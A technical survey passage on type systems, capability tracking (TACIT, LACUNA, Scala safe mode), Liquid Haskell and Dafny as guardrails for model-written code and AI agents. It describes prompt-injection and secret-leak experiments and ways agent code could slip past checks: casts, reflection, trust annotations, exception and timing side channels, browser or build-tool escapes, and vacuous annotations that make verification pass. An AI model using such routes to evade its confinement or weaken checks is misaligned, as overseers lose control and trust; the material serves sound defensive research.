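This code compiles under TypeScript's usual settings because the compiler assumes that every lookup in a list of numbers finds a number. If the list is empty, the code returns `undefined` instead. A programmer can also switch off the checks for a particular value by writing `as any` after it. The checker built by Mündler and colleagues supports `as any`, so a model under type constraints can still use it to avoid the type checks.

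The types also don't limit what a program does to the computer that runs it. A function that deletes a folder takes the folder's name as a string, and the compiler accepts any string.

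## Scala types that restrict input and authority

A programmer can restrict the input of a function that deletes folders by defining a type for the names of folders that the program may delete, and having the function accept only that type instead of any string. The programmer can also restrict the function's authority by requiring the caller to hold a separate value that stands for permission to delete. Authority here means the effects a function can have on files, networks and the rest of the outside world. Researchers have tried both restrictions on model-written code in Scala, a general-purpose language with a rich type system.

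### Types that the model writes for itself

*TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) uses three calls to have language models harden their own Scala code. The first call writes a function from a description. The second takes the description and the code, and lists weaknesses without writing any code. The third takes the description, the code and the list, and rewrites the function under an instruction to use Scala's types to remove the weaknesses.

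One task was to write a function that averages a list of ages. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote a function that takes a list of integers, so it accepts ages of −5 and 4,000. It also returned 0.0 for an empty list, as if everyone in it were newborn. The rewritten function takes a list of values of a new type, `Age`. The idea in compact form is:

```
def averageAge(ages: List[Int]): Double            // before

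sealed trait Age:                                  // after
  def value: Int

object Age:
  private case class ValidAge(value: Int) extends Age
  def from(n: Int): Option[Age] =
    if 0 <= n && n <= 120 then Some(ValidAge(n)) else None

def averageAge(ages: List[Age]): Option[Double]
```

`sealed` allows only code in the same file to define new kinds of `Age`, and `private` hides the one kind that exists. So other code can get an `Age` only by calling `Age.from`, which returns `None` for a number outside the range. The result type `Option[Double]` means "a number or nothing", so the caller has to handle the case of an empty list.

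The validating constructor checks at run time that a number lies between 0 and 120, and the type records that the check has happened. The compiler does not prove that the number is in range. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky, 2026) extends the language with refinement types that would let a programmer write the range into the type itself. A validating constructor needs no such extension, but it catches a bad number only when the number enters the program.

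This guarantee holds only if there is no other way to make a value of the type, and a model can easily leave one open. In another published example, the pipeline defined a type `Filename` whose validating function allows only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. But the class behind it has a public constructor, so other code can skip the validation by writing `new Filename("../secret")`, and the compiler will accept it.

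### Small tests with one confounded comparison

Sternfeld and colleagues used six open-weight models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, but they report graded security results for only the three that specialise in code: Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, CodeLlama 70B and DeepSeek Coder 33B. Four tasks tested whether a function handles bad input, such as a negative age or an empty matrix. Five tested for injection, in which an attacker supplies input that another program treats as code. For example, a visitor to a website might enter a script as their name, and other visitors' browsers would run it.

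Each model did the tasks with a plain prompt, with a prompt that asked for robust code using Scala's types, and with the three-call pipeline. The researchers graded the programs by hand, and their grades add up as follows:

| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for safe types | Three-call pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-input checks passed, of 30 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Programs fully safe from injection, of 15 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
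| Programs in the injection tasks that compile and work, of 15 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

The improvement is large, but each combination of task, model and prompt has only one grade, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the models tried again. Some grades are also questionable. The researchers counted every plain-prompt program for finding a file as open to injection, but the one they print passes the file name to the `find` command as a separate argument. Scala runs such a command without a shell, the program that would interpret characters like semicolons, so an attacker could not use them to add a second command. CodeLlama's pipeline code for matrix convolution, a common image-processing operation, passed three of the bad-input checks even though it gave wrong results on ordinary input.

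It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the types. The prompt that asked for safe types produced only 6 safe programs out of 15. The pipeline adds a list of specific weaknesses and a second draft, either of which could help even in a language without static types. Sternfeld and colleagues found that the pipeline also did better than a method in which the model first writes a plan that considers security, but that method doesn't review finished code either. Running the same three calls without mentioning types would separate the effect of the types from that of the list and the second draft.

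All three graded models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may need less help to avoid such basic mistakes.

### No reliable code for the Stainless verifier

The same researchers first tried a stronger check using Stainless, a verifier for a subset of Scala. The programmer states properties such as preconditions and postconditions, and Stainless tries to prove them for every input. The researchers asked all six models to write both the code and the conditions for three small tasks: computing Fibonacci numbers, computing factorials, and testing whether one list is part of another. Some runs included two worked examples in the prompt.

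None of the models consistently wrote code that compiled. They made syntax errors and used ordinary Scala functions that Stainless lacks, such as `println` and the list operation `sliding`. Sternfeld and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little Stainless code in training. Their paper describes no step that returned compiler errors to the models, although such feedback helped greatly in the Rust experiments described earlier. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with feedback.

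One factorial program compiled only because the model had marked its main functions with `@library`. This annotation tells Stainless to skip functions that somebody has already verified elsewhere, but nobody had verified these. The factorial function had no precondition against negative numbers, so given one, it would call itself on ever smaller numbers until the program crashed. Negative input was the main fault the researchers had wanted the conditions to exclude.

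A model that writes its own types or conditions can make the check arbitrarily weak. To guard against a careless or hostile model, someone else has to set the types in advance and prevent the model from switching off the checks.

### Types that record what code can reach

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), by Scala's designer Martin Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system called TACIT in which the people who set up an AI agent are responsible for the types that restrict input and authority. The agent can act on the world only by submitting pieces of Scala code, and TACIT runs each piece only if it compiles.

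The method relies on capabilities, which are values that code must hold to perform effects such as reading a file or contacting a website. Code can't create its own capabilities, so it can use only those it is given. Code that tries to send data without a network capability in scope does not compile, because the function that sends data requires one as an argument.

Capabilities on their own do not show which ones a function has kept for later use. An experimental extension of Scala's type checker, called capture checking, adds this information to the types:

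```
String -> Unit         uses no capabilities: a "pure" function
String ->{f} Unit      may use the file f
String => Unit         may use any capability
```

All three are functions that take a string and return nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`. The compiler works out the set in braces from the body of the function. It then applies a subtyping rule:

```
String ->{C} Unit  is a subtype of  String ->{D} Unit
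    when D covers every capability in C
```

Capture checking compares two sets where a refinement checker would have to prove a logical implication, so it needs no SMT solver. The compiler checks a typical piece of agent code in under a second. The set it computes for a function may include capabilities the function never uses, so it can reject harmless code, such as a function that writes to `f` only in a branch that never runs.

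The same rule lets TACIT give out temporary access. Here an agent asks for the folder `/data` and tries to keep its access after the permission has expired:

```
val reader = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  () => access("/data/report.txt").read()
}
reader()
```

The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability, makes it available inside the braces and cancels it at the closing brace. The agent's code returns a function that would read the file later. That function's type must refer to the capability, but the type of `reader` cannot, because the capability does not exist outside the braces. The compiler therefore rejects the program. The library still checks individual file paths at run time and stops the code with an error if it tries to access a file outside `/data`.

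### Closing the ways around the type checker

In ordinary Scala, a cast overrides the type checker, much as `as any` does in TypeScript:

```
val leak: String ->{net} Unit = s => send(net, s)
val harmless = leak.asInstanceOf[String -> Unit]
```

The value `harmless` now has the type of a pure function, but it still sends its input over the network. Reflection causes a similar problem. It lets a running program look up classes and functions by name, so the program can call a function that opens a connection without the compiler detecting the call.

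Safe mode is a subset of Scala without these features. Scala's *Safe Mode* reference page lists six restrictions:

- Code may not use casts or pattern matches that the compiler cannot check.
- It may not use the library module that holds the deliberately unsafe features of capture checking.
- It may not use annotations that turn off checks.
- It may not use reflection.
- The compiler must run capture checking, and must also track changes to stored data.
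- Code may use global objects only if they are themselves safe.

Tracking changes to stored data prevents a function from leaking a secret by saving it in a variable that other code can read. The rule on global objects covers effects that a library performs without requiring a capability. Scala's usual `println`, for instance, prints to the screen from anywhere, so safe mode rejects it.

An agent limited to such code could do nothing visible. Programmers therefore write trusted libraries outside safe mode and mark them `@assumeSafe`. In the reference page's example, an email function shows each message to the user and sends it only after the user agrees. The agent can call that function but not the unrestricted one inside it. VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction* points out that agent code cannot use the annotation, because it could then declare anything safe. This restriction closes the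 kind of gap that the `@library` annotation opened in Stainless.

The compiler team introduced safe mode as an experimental feature in Scala 3.8.3 (Mazur, *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*). The one language feature that became stable in Scala 3.9, the long-term support release of September 2026, is unrelated to capabilities (Mazur, 2026, *Scala 3.9 LTS released!*). Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

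### Data that an agent can process but not read

Suppose a company wants an agent to summarise a confidential contract without revealing the text to the cloud model that the agent runs on. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can use, does not prevent this leak. The agent needs permission to read the file and to contact the model, and with both it can send the text to the model.

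TACIT returns the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can work on the contents only through functions such as `map`:

```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The thin arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. An agent can count the words in a contract or convert a secret key to capitals, and the result comes back in a new wrapper. If it tries to print the key, the compiler finds a capability where none is allowed:

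```
key.map(k => println(k))

found:     String ->{io} Unit
required:  String -> Unit
```

The capability `io` stands for permission to print. Writing the key to a file or sending it to a website fails for the same reason.

To summarise a contract, the agent's code passes the wrapped text to a second, trusted language model that the company runs on its own computers. The summary comes back wrapped as well. If the code prints it outside `map`, a separate channel sends the text to the user's screen, and the cloud model receives only the word "Classified" and some asterisks. In the next turn, the agent can still use the summary, for example to compute its length, but can't read it. The wrapper therefore hides data from the agent and the cloud model's provider, but not from the user.

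The types cannot prevent the trusted model from retaining the contract and repeating it in answer to a later, unclassified question. Odersky and colleagues leave it to the people who install the model to prevent this.

### Experiments with secrets and hostile instructions

To test the wrapper, the team gave agents a small software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys for online services. The agents had to do 12 ordinary tasks, each combined with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. In 11 further tasks, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext, such as an emergency change of passwords. The agents did everything once with wrapped secrets and once with plain strings. The figures are the numbers of trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

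| Model | Wrapped: all 131 trials | Plain: 120 injection trials | Plain: 11 requests for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper in place, whereas without it the outcome depended on how cautiously the model behaved. If the compiler and library are correct, the wrapper must prevent leaks, so the experiment mainly tests the implementation. The test was moderately hard, since some injections contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files, but none of the attacks that the team describes searched for faults in the compiler or the library.

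The agents could still complete ordinary tasks with the wrapper in place. Claude completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers do not attribute Claude's higher score to the wrapper. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini to run AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel booking. One of 1,926 attacks succeeded, and it counted as a success only under the benchmark's simple text-matching rule. The attacker had praised a rival hotel in a review, and the agent quoted the review to the user but booked the right hotel.

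CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a program runs, also let only one attack through. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks in all four domains, including 81.4% against TACIT's 52.9% in office work. With Gemini, TACIT was ahead in banking and travel and behind in the other two. Odersky and colleagues nonetheless call the two systems' completion rates comparable. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without a defence.

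The protection in the AgentDojo test seems to come from the wrapper, which hides hostile text from the agent, and may depend little on pure functions. In the published interfaces for this test, functions such as `sendEmail` require no capability, and the agent's instructions discuss side effects inside `map`.

On tasks without attackers, the team compared agents that write capability-checked Scala with agents that call the same tools in the usual way. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models each scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala in both domains tested. On 300 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without. In the customer-service tests, at most 7.9% of the code snippets had to be retried after a compiler error, usually only once or twice. An agent can thus work under these types with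 little loss in performance, at least when the tools have simple, clearly typed interfaces.

### The scope around a gap as the permission set

TACIT gives the agent a library and lets its code request access. Several of the same researchers built a system in which a programmer grants access by choosing where in a program to call the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, add one function to Scala:

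```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

A call to `agent` is a gap in the program. When the running program reaches it, a language model receives the task, the surrounding code and the required type `T`, and writes code to fill the gap. The compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. If it fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The new code can use the variables, functions and capabilities that are in scope at that point and no others, so the scope is the agent's permission set:

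```
withFile("report.txt") { file =>
  val summary: String = agent("summarise the report")
  ...
}
val title: String = agent("suggest a title")
```

In this example, the model can read the report while it fills the gap inside the braces. It has no file to read when it fills in the title, regardless of any injected instruction. Safe mode is needed here too, because without it, code could use reflection or an external program to get around the scope.

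LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model has to subtract 50 from an account balance and return the new balance as a number, but it writes a correct subtraction followed by a line that returns text. In a language such as Python, the subtraction would run before the error appeared, and a retry might subtract another 50. LACUNA runs neither line, so the balance stays the same until the model submits code that compiles.

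The cloud model can also leave a gap inside a `map` over classified text. A trusted local model then reads the text and writes code to fill the gap. This code must still be pure, so it cannot leak the text. In TACIT, by contrast, the cloud model has to write the processing code in advance, without access to the text.

The researchers combined host programs with good and bad code in about 400 test cases, all of which behaved as intended. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded, 7 of them with Gemini. The researchers link such successes to scopes that grant more authority than a task needs, and to misuse of authority the task does need.

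LACUNA's performance was less even than TACIT's, though their scores are not directly comparable because the researchers tested them with different models. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA. The paper calls this on par with ordinary tool calls, but those solved 90.0%, and the gap in the retail domain was 22 points. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and tool calls solved 33.2%. In the telecom domain, the compiler rejected 89% of that model's code, which kept bad code from running but left the agent unable to make progress.

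### Misused permissions, exceptions and trusted code

An agent can use its authority badly. In VirtusLab's example, an agent asked to tidy a photo collection deletes all the photos. The task requires permission to change the folder, and the delete function's type doesn't specify which photos the owner wants to keep. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but a person has to choose them.

That person also has to anticipate every way an agent could get around the restrictions. The Scala Days conference abstract *AI on your desktop* (2026) describes an agent that accesses files and the network through TACIT but also controls a web browser. An attacker could have it open a local file in the browser, or take a screenshot and send it to a cloud service. The speaker's remedy is an additional capability for the browser, with wrapped types for pages and images.

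External programs leave a similar gap. Capture checking applies only to the Scala code that the agent submits, so for external programs the protection is a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues suggest restricting the list to safe commands and give `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as an example. But `sbt` runs Scala code from a project's build files, so an agent that may edit those files and start `sbt` can run code that safe mode has never checked. The researchers do recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox.

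Information can also escape through exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. Safe mode does not track them, because almost any operation can fail and a capability for each possible failure would be too cumbersome. Consider this code, where `key` is a wrapped secret:

```
key.map(k => if k(0) < 'M' then 1 / 0 else 0)
```

The function compiles because it is pure, but it divides by zero if the first character of the key comes before M. An agent that could see the error would learn whether it does. Six such yes-or-no answers can identify one of 64 possible characters, so 240 runs would reveal a 40-character key. TACIT therefore catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like other classified data. If the code loops for ten seconds instead of dividing by zero, the agent can learn the same fact by timing the run. Odersky and colleagues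 say they do not protect against timing leaks.

Every guarantee also depends on the trusted code. The annotation `@assumeSafe` does not verify a library, so the programmer who adds it is responsible for verifying the library by other means. If a file function accepts any path that starts with `/data`, it also accepts `/data/../keys`, which leads out of that folder, and every agent that can call the function can reach the keys. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines of Scala, few enough for people to review carefully. The interfaces for particular tasks add to that total.

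Machine-checked proofs exist for the theory of capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one in Lean for a version that sorts capabilities into kinds. These proofs cover small mathematical models of the language, but users must also trust the compiler, which is much larger. No corresponding proof exists yet for safe mode, and the release notes *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1* list fixes to the compiler's safe-mode checks.

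None of these types guarantees a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future version of LACUNA could give a gap a refinement type, so that the compiler would check the value as well as the authority used to produce it.

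## Liquid Haskell annotations written by a language model

Refinement types that check values already exist for Haskell. Liquid Haskell, a plugin for the Haskell compiler, reads refinements from specially marked comments and sends the resulting verification conditions to an SMT solver. Because the refinements sit in comments, they have no effect on the running program. This one, from a UC San Diego page on the tool, protects memory in ByteString, a Haskell library for raw bytes:

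```
{-@ data ByteString = PS
      { pay :: ForeignPtr Word8
      , off :: {v:Nat | v <= fplen pay}
      , len :: {v:Nat | off + v <= fplen pay} } @-}
```

A byte string is a window onto a block of memory. Here `pay` points to the block, `fplen pay` is the block's size, `off` is where the window starts, and `len` is the window's length. The last condition requires the window to end inside the block. Wherever the library builds a byte string, the solver has to prove that the window fits.

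A UC San Diego presentation lists eight Haskell libraries and modules with 11,512 lines of code, for which people wrote 977 lines of specifications, or about one for every twelve lines of code. A tool named LHC uses a language model to write the specifications instead. How much the model has to write depends on what Liquid Haskell can infer on its own.

### Inferring conditions by deletion

"Liquid" is short for "logically qualified". *Liquid Types* (Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, 2008) restricts each refinement to simple conditions from a finite list, joined by "and". The list contains patterns such as 0 ≤ v and ⋆ ≤ v, where the star stands for any variable in scope. To find an unknown refinement, the algorithm assumes every condition on the list and deletes those that fail.

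One of their examples adds up the whole numbers from 0 to k:

```
sum k
  | k < 0     = 0
  | otherwise = k + sum (k - 1)
```

Suppose the list contains four conditions on the result v: 0 ≤ v, k ≤ v, v < k and v ≤ 0. The algorithm checks each branch of the function. If k is negative, the result is 0, so every condition has to hold for v = 0. Otherwise the result is s + k, where s is the result of the recursive call. The algorithm can assume that s meets all the conditions still on the list, with k − 1 in place of k.

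```
start:                            0 ≤ v,  k ≤ v,  v < k,  v ≤ 0

k < 0, v = 0
    0 < k is false                delete v < k

k ≥ 0, v = s + k, assuming 0 ≤ s, k - 1 ≤ s and s ≤ 0
    k = 1, s = 0 gives v = 1      delete v ≤ 0

k ≥ 0, v = s + k, assuming 0 ≤ s and k - 1 ≤ s
    0 ≤ s + k holds
    k ≤ s + k holds               nothing more to delete
```

The two remaining conditions also hold in the first branch, so the algorithm stops with this type:

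```
sum : k:int → int{v | 0 ≤ v and k ≤ v}
```

The algorithm starts with the whole list because some conditions hold only when others are assumed too. On its own, k ≤ v would fail. For k = 0 it would allow s to be −1, making the result −1, which is less than k. With 0 ≤ v also on the list, s cannot be negative. Each step removes at least one condition from a finite list, so the process always ends, leaving the strongest combination of listed conditions that passes the checks.

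Liquid Haskell infers the conditions inside ByteString's functions. For example, a tutorial on Hackage, Haskell's package archive, describes a function that scans a byte string until it reaches a byte other than the given one. Without any annotation on the inner loop, Liquid Haskell infers that the loop's counter stays between 0 and the string's length, and concludes that every memory read is safe.

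Rondon and colleagues tested the method on OCaml programs for which an earlier system needed annotations amounting to 31% of the program text. With one fixed list of conditions about array bounds, the share fell to under 1%. A few programs needed one or two extra conditions. The tool also found an error in an open-source library, where a function's bounds check was too weak.

### Beyond the listed conditions

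The type inferred for `sum` is true but weak. For k ≥ 0, the result is exactly k(k + 1)/2. The algorithm cannot find this condition unless somebody puts it on the list, and the condition is outside linear arithmetic because it multiplies k by itself.

Liquid types also exclude "for all", which makes it awkward to state that an array is in ascending order. Montenegro, Nieva and colleagues, in *Extending Liquid Types to Arrays*, extend the system for this reason. For lists, a programmer can often avoid the quantifier by attaching a condition to the data type. An exercise in the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 5520*, a programming course, asks students to complete a definition of this kind:

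```
data OrderedList a =
    Nil
  | Cons { hd :: a, tl :: OrderedList {v:a | hd <= v} }
```

A list is either empty or has a first element `hd` and a remainder `tl`. The refinement requires every element of `tl` to be at least as large as `hd`. Since `tl` is itself an ordered list, the same holds at every later position. With this definition, Liquid Haskell rejects an insertion function that always puts the new element at the front.

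For properties that need a real proof, Liquid Haskell offers refinement reflection. It copies a function's definition into the logic, so that refinements can mention the function and the checker can unfold its definition. The programmer states a theorem as the result type of a function and proves it by writing that function. For example, joining three lists gives the same result whichever pair the program joins first:

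```
assoc : xs, ys, zs → { (xs ++ ys) ++ zs == xs ++ (ys ++ zs) }
assoc []       ys zs = ()
assoc (x : xs) ys zs = assoc xs ys zs
```

The symbol `++` joins two lists. The function returns the empty value `()` because only its type matters. When the first list is empty, unfolding `++` turns both sides into `ys ++ zs`. Otherwise the recursive call proves the equation for a list that is one element shorter, and unfolding adds `x` to the front of both sides. The function is thus a proof by induction. Liquid Haskell also has to prove that the recursion ends, as it does for ordinary functions.

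*LWeb* (2019), a project to prevent web applications from leaking information, used Liquid Haskell with reflection as a proof assistant. Its main proof developer, a Haskell programmer, did not have to learn a separate language such as Coq. The solver split proofs into cases automatically, but people still wrote the proofs, so reflection gives up part of the automation that makes liquid types attractive.

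### A model that annotates whole packages

Programmers still need to write some annotations when they use inference, even without reflection. Jhala and Vazou explain that the algorithm infers a function's precondition from the calls to it, and the author of a library cannot see the calls that future users will make. They recommend that programmers write the types of all exported functions, those that outside code can use, and leave the private ones to the algorithm. Liquid Haskell also takes many of its candidate conditions from annotations that programmers have already written, so a person first has to think of a condition like `off + v <= fplen pay`.

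*Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference* (Sakkas, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) presents LHC, which uses a language model to write refinement types for every function in a package. The model can invent conditions that aren't on any predefined list, and Liquid Haskell checks the proposed types and rejects those that are false.

True conditions can still be the wrong ones, which makes annotating a package harder than annotating its functions one at a time. Jhala and Vazou give an example that shows why, although they use it to explain ordinary inference:

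```
abs x  = if 0 <= x then x else 0 - x
main y = assert (0 <= abs y)
```

The call to `assert` passes only if the checker can prove the condition in brackets. When it checks `main`, the checker sees the type of `abs` and not its code. Here are three types that a model might propose for `abs`, with v as the result:

| Proposed condition | Does `abs` meet it? | Does `main` then pass? |
|---|---|---|
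| 0 < v | No, because `abs 0` is 0 | |
| x ≤ v | Yes | No |
| 0 ≤ v | Yes | Yes |

The checker accepts the annotation x ≤ v when it checks `abs` alone, and the error appears only in `main`. A tool then has to trace the error back to an annotation that the checker has already accepted. In a package with hundreds of functions, a search over candidate types has to find a combination that is compatible across functions.

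The researchers tested LHC on three Haskell packages in which refinement types enforce properties ranging from the internal rules of data structures to low-level memory safety. Experts had needed several days to weeks to annotate these packages. For LHC, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, an open model, and carefully chose what code to show it for each function. LHC then generated types for up to 94% of the functions in a few hours.

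LHC's model was trained for the task, had finished code to annotate and worked with a checker in the loop. The larger models in the Stainless experiment had none of these advantages. A current frontier model would probably need less of this help, since StarCoder dates from 2023.

Even the best result, 94%, left some functions for a person to annotate, and these may well be the hard ones. Solvers can also search for annotations without a language model. *Counterexample-Guided Inference of Modular Specifications* (Hallahan, Jhala and Piskac, 2025) describes a method that can draw on an infinite set of possible conditions in linear integer arithmetic instead of a finite list.

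### Annotations that match the code but not the intention

LHC annotates code that already exists. An accepted annotation is consistent with that code, but the code may not do what its author wanted. Suppose a programmer reverses the comparison in a function that should return the larger of two numbers:

```
max x y = if x > y then y else x
```

If a function should return the larger of two integers, `x` and `y`, but returns the smaller, a model can still give the result the type `{v:Int | v <= x && v <= y}`. The checker will accept this type because the code satisfies it. The annotation makes the bug part of the function's contract, so if someone later corrects the code, the corrected version will fail the check.

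An annotation can also be true but guarantee nothing. For example, every function that returns an integer meets the condition `true`, and researchers have measured how often models write specifications of this sort for Dafny. A precondition can also be empty because it excludes every possible argument. In one of Jhala and Vazou's examples, the precondition is "false", so no program could ever call the function, and its body passes whatever the result type claims. Calls from elsewhere in the package would expose such a precondition, but an exported function may have no callers there. The share of functions with accepted types therefore does not measure how much the types guarantee.

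However, a model cannot weaken a requirement that people wrote, such as the requirement that a read through a pointer use an address inside the memory block. If the model gives too weak a type to a function between an exported function and the read, the proof for the read fails. So when a whole library passes, its reads are safe for all inputs that its exported functions allow, even if nobody has reviewed the private functions' types. Jhala and Vazou's recommendation therefore also suits a language model, with people writing or reviewing the exported types and the model filling in the rest.

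A reviewer can test an exported type with examples. For `max` with arguments 3 and 5, the type should permit the result 5 and exclude 3. The type above permits 3 and excludes 5, and the empty type permits both.

This safety argument fails if the model may use the keyword `assume`, which makes Liquid Haskell accept an annotation without checking the function. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025), in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, use it for a function that generates unused names, because that function calls a library function about which Liquid Haskell has little built-in information. They advise programmers to justify each such assumption in writing. A guardrail has to stop the model from using the keyword, as Scala's safe mode does with `@assumeSafe`.

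Carefully written annotations can miss bugs as well. Domínguez and Spiwack used Liquid Haskell for a common task in compilers, which is to replace a variable in a piece of code with another expression. Their annotation on the function `substitute` requires every free variable in the result, meaning every variable that the code takes from outside, to belong to a given set. They then introduced a deliberate error, and Liquid Haskell reported nothing. The faulty function did this:

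```
replace y by x in   λx. y
wanted:             λz. x     (always returns the outer x)
result:             λx. x     (returns its own input)
```

The original function ignores its input and returns the outer variable y. After the replacement it should return the outer x, but the function's input is also named x and captures it. The result has no free variables, so it meets the annotation. The annotation does not require the code to rename a function's input, on entering the function, if the name is already in use. Liquid Haskell's logic does not naturally express rules about the order of steps. Domínguez and Spiwack enforced this one with an ordinary type whose contents are hidden, so that the only way to add a name to the set is to call a function that also renames it where necessary.

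### People who use liquid types

Domínguez and Spiwack still ended up favouring refinement types for everyday programming. An earlier library had enforced similar rules about variables with Haskell's ordinary types, but this required an ingenious design. With Liquid Haskell, the existing `substitute` function passed the checks without any change to its code. But they also had to build a prototype extension that lets the solver reason about lookup tables, and they don't consider the technology ready for everyday use yet.

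In *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (2025), Gamboa, Reese, Fonseca and Aldrich asked why so few developers use liquid types. Focusing on Liquid Haskell, they identified nine barriers in three groups: the experience of working with the tool, the difficulty of applying it to large and complex codebases, and the difficulty of understanding how verification works.

A language model can take over the labour of writing annotations, but much of the other difficulty remains. When verification fails, somebody still has to understand why, and inference makes that harder. If the algorithm deletes a condition in one function, the error may appear in another, as with `abs` and `main`. *Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (2018) calls the resulting error messages obscure and proposes an interactive tool. The programmer marks a refinement as unknown, and the tool shows which conditions from the finite list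 could go there and which of them conflict with the rest of the program. Clearer messages might help a model as much as a person, since both use them to decide what to try next.

The choice of language also matters, because a loop like LHC's would be of little use with a checker that misses bugs: the model's mistakes could pass along with its correct annotations. Aebi and Furia describe Liquid Haskell as arguably the most developed implementation of liquid types for a real-world language. Similar systems exist for other languages, including Flux for Rust and LiquidJava for Java. When Aebi and Furia tried LiquidJava, it crashed on several examples and missed bugs in programs that use generics, a common Java feature.

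### Liquid Haskell's own foundations

Liquid Haskell has a large trusted base, which includes the Haskell compiler, the refinement checker and the SMT solver. *Lava* (Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) points to a less visible component, the translation from Haskell into the solver's logic, which earlier theoretical work had only partly described.

The translation needs care because the same name can have different meanings in Haskell and in the solver's logic. In Haskell, the list lookup `get` has no result for an index past the end of the list, and its refinement type excludes such calls. Every function in the solver's logic, however, has a result for every input. A refinement that mentions `get` refers to the logic's version, so the proof applies to the program only if the two versions agree wherever the Haskell version has a result.

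Lava translates programs that Liquid Haskell has accepted into Rocq. For each function, it produces a dependently typed Rocq function, which carries proofs that it meets its refinements, and a relation between the function's inputs and outputs. It also proves that the two correspond. Where Liquid Haskell implicitly accepts an integer greater than 5 as an integer greater than 0, Lava inserts a conversion that needs its own proof. An automatic proof procedure in Rocq replaces Liquid Haskell's solver, and a person can complete the proofs where it fails.

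If every proof succeeds, users no longer have to trust the SMT solver's answers for that program. Rothgang and colleagues also prove that the translation preserves inconsistencies, so a contradiction in the verified program remains a contradiction in Rocq. They tested Lava on eight representative programs, and its automatic procedure completed all the resulting proofs. So far, Lava covers only part of the language. It doesn't support some features, including polymorphic functions, which can work on lists of any element type and are common throughout Haskell libraries.

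One gap between the proof and the running program remains on both sides of the translation. Liquid Haskell treats the type `Int` as the unbounded integers of mathematics and `Double` as the real numbers, as *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes, and Lava also translates `Int` to unbounded integers. On a 64-bit computer, an `Int` stops at 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Consider this function:

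```
{-@ next :: x:Int -> {v:Int | x < v} @-}
next x = x + 1
```

The condition holds for every mathematical integer, so the check succeeds, but for the largest `Int` the program returns the most negative one. A program that adds the lengths of several byte strings to decide how much memory to request can overflow in the same way, and then write past the end of a block that was proved large enough.

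## Dafny programs that pass the verifier without proving the requirement

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its `int` is unbounded in the running program as well as in the proof, so it avoids the overflow problem that Liquid Haskell has with `Int`. The two tools otherwise work similarly. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes how Dafny translates a program and its specification into an intermediate language called Boogie, and the SMT solver Z3 checks the resulting verification conditions. A compiler then turns the program into C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python. Microsoft researchers created Dafny, and Amazon now supports it. Amazon has also written authorization and encryption logic for its cloud services in Dafny and uses the generated Java code in production, according to *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024).

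*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

`ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `requires` introduces a precondition. A postcondition does the same job as a refinement on the result type, which here would be `{v:Int | v == n * (n + 1) / 2}`. As in Liquid Haskell, the author has to write this formula.

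The author also has to write the loop invariants, which are conditions that hold each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Dafny cannot run the loop for every possible n, so it proves three statements about the invariants instead:

```
before the loop:   i = 0 and s = 0        0 = 0 · 1 / 2
after each pass:   s grows by i + 1       i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2
after the loop:    i ≤ n, but not i < n   i = n, so s = n(n+1)/2
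```

If a proof fails, Dafny reports where, and it can sometimes give a concrete counterexample, as *AxDafny* (2026) notes. A model can use these messages to correct the code or add an invariant.

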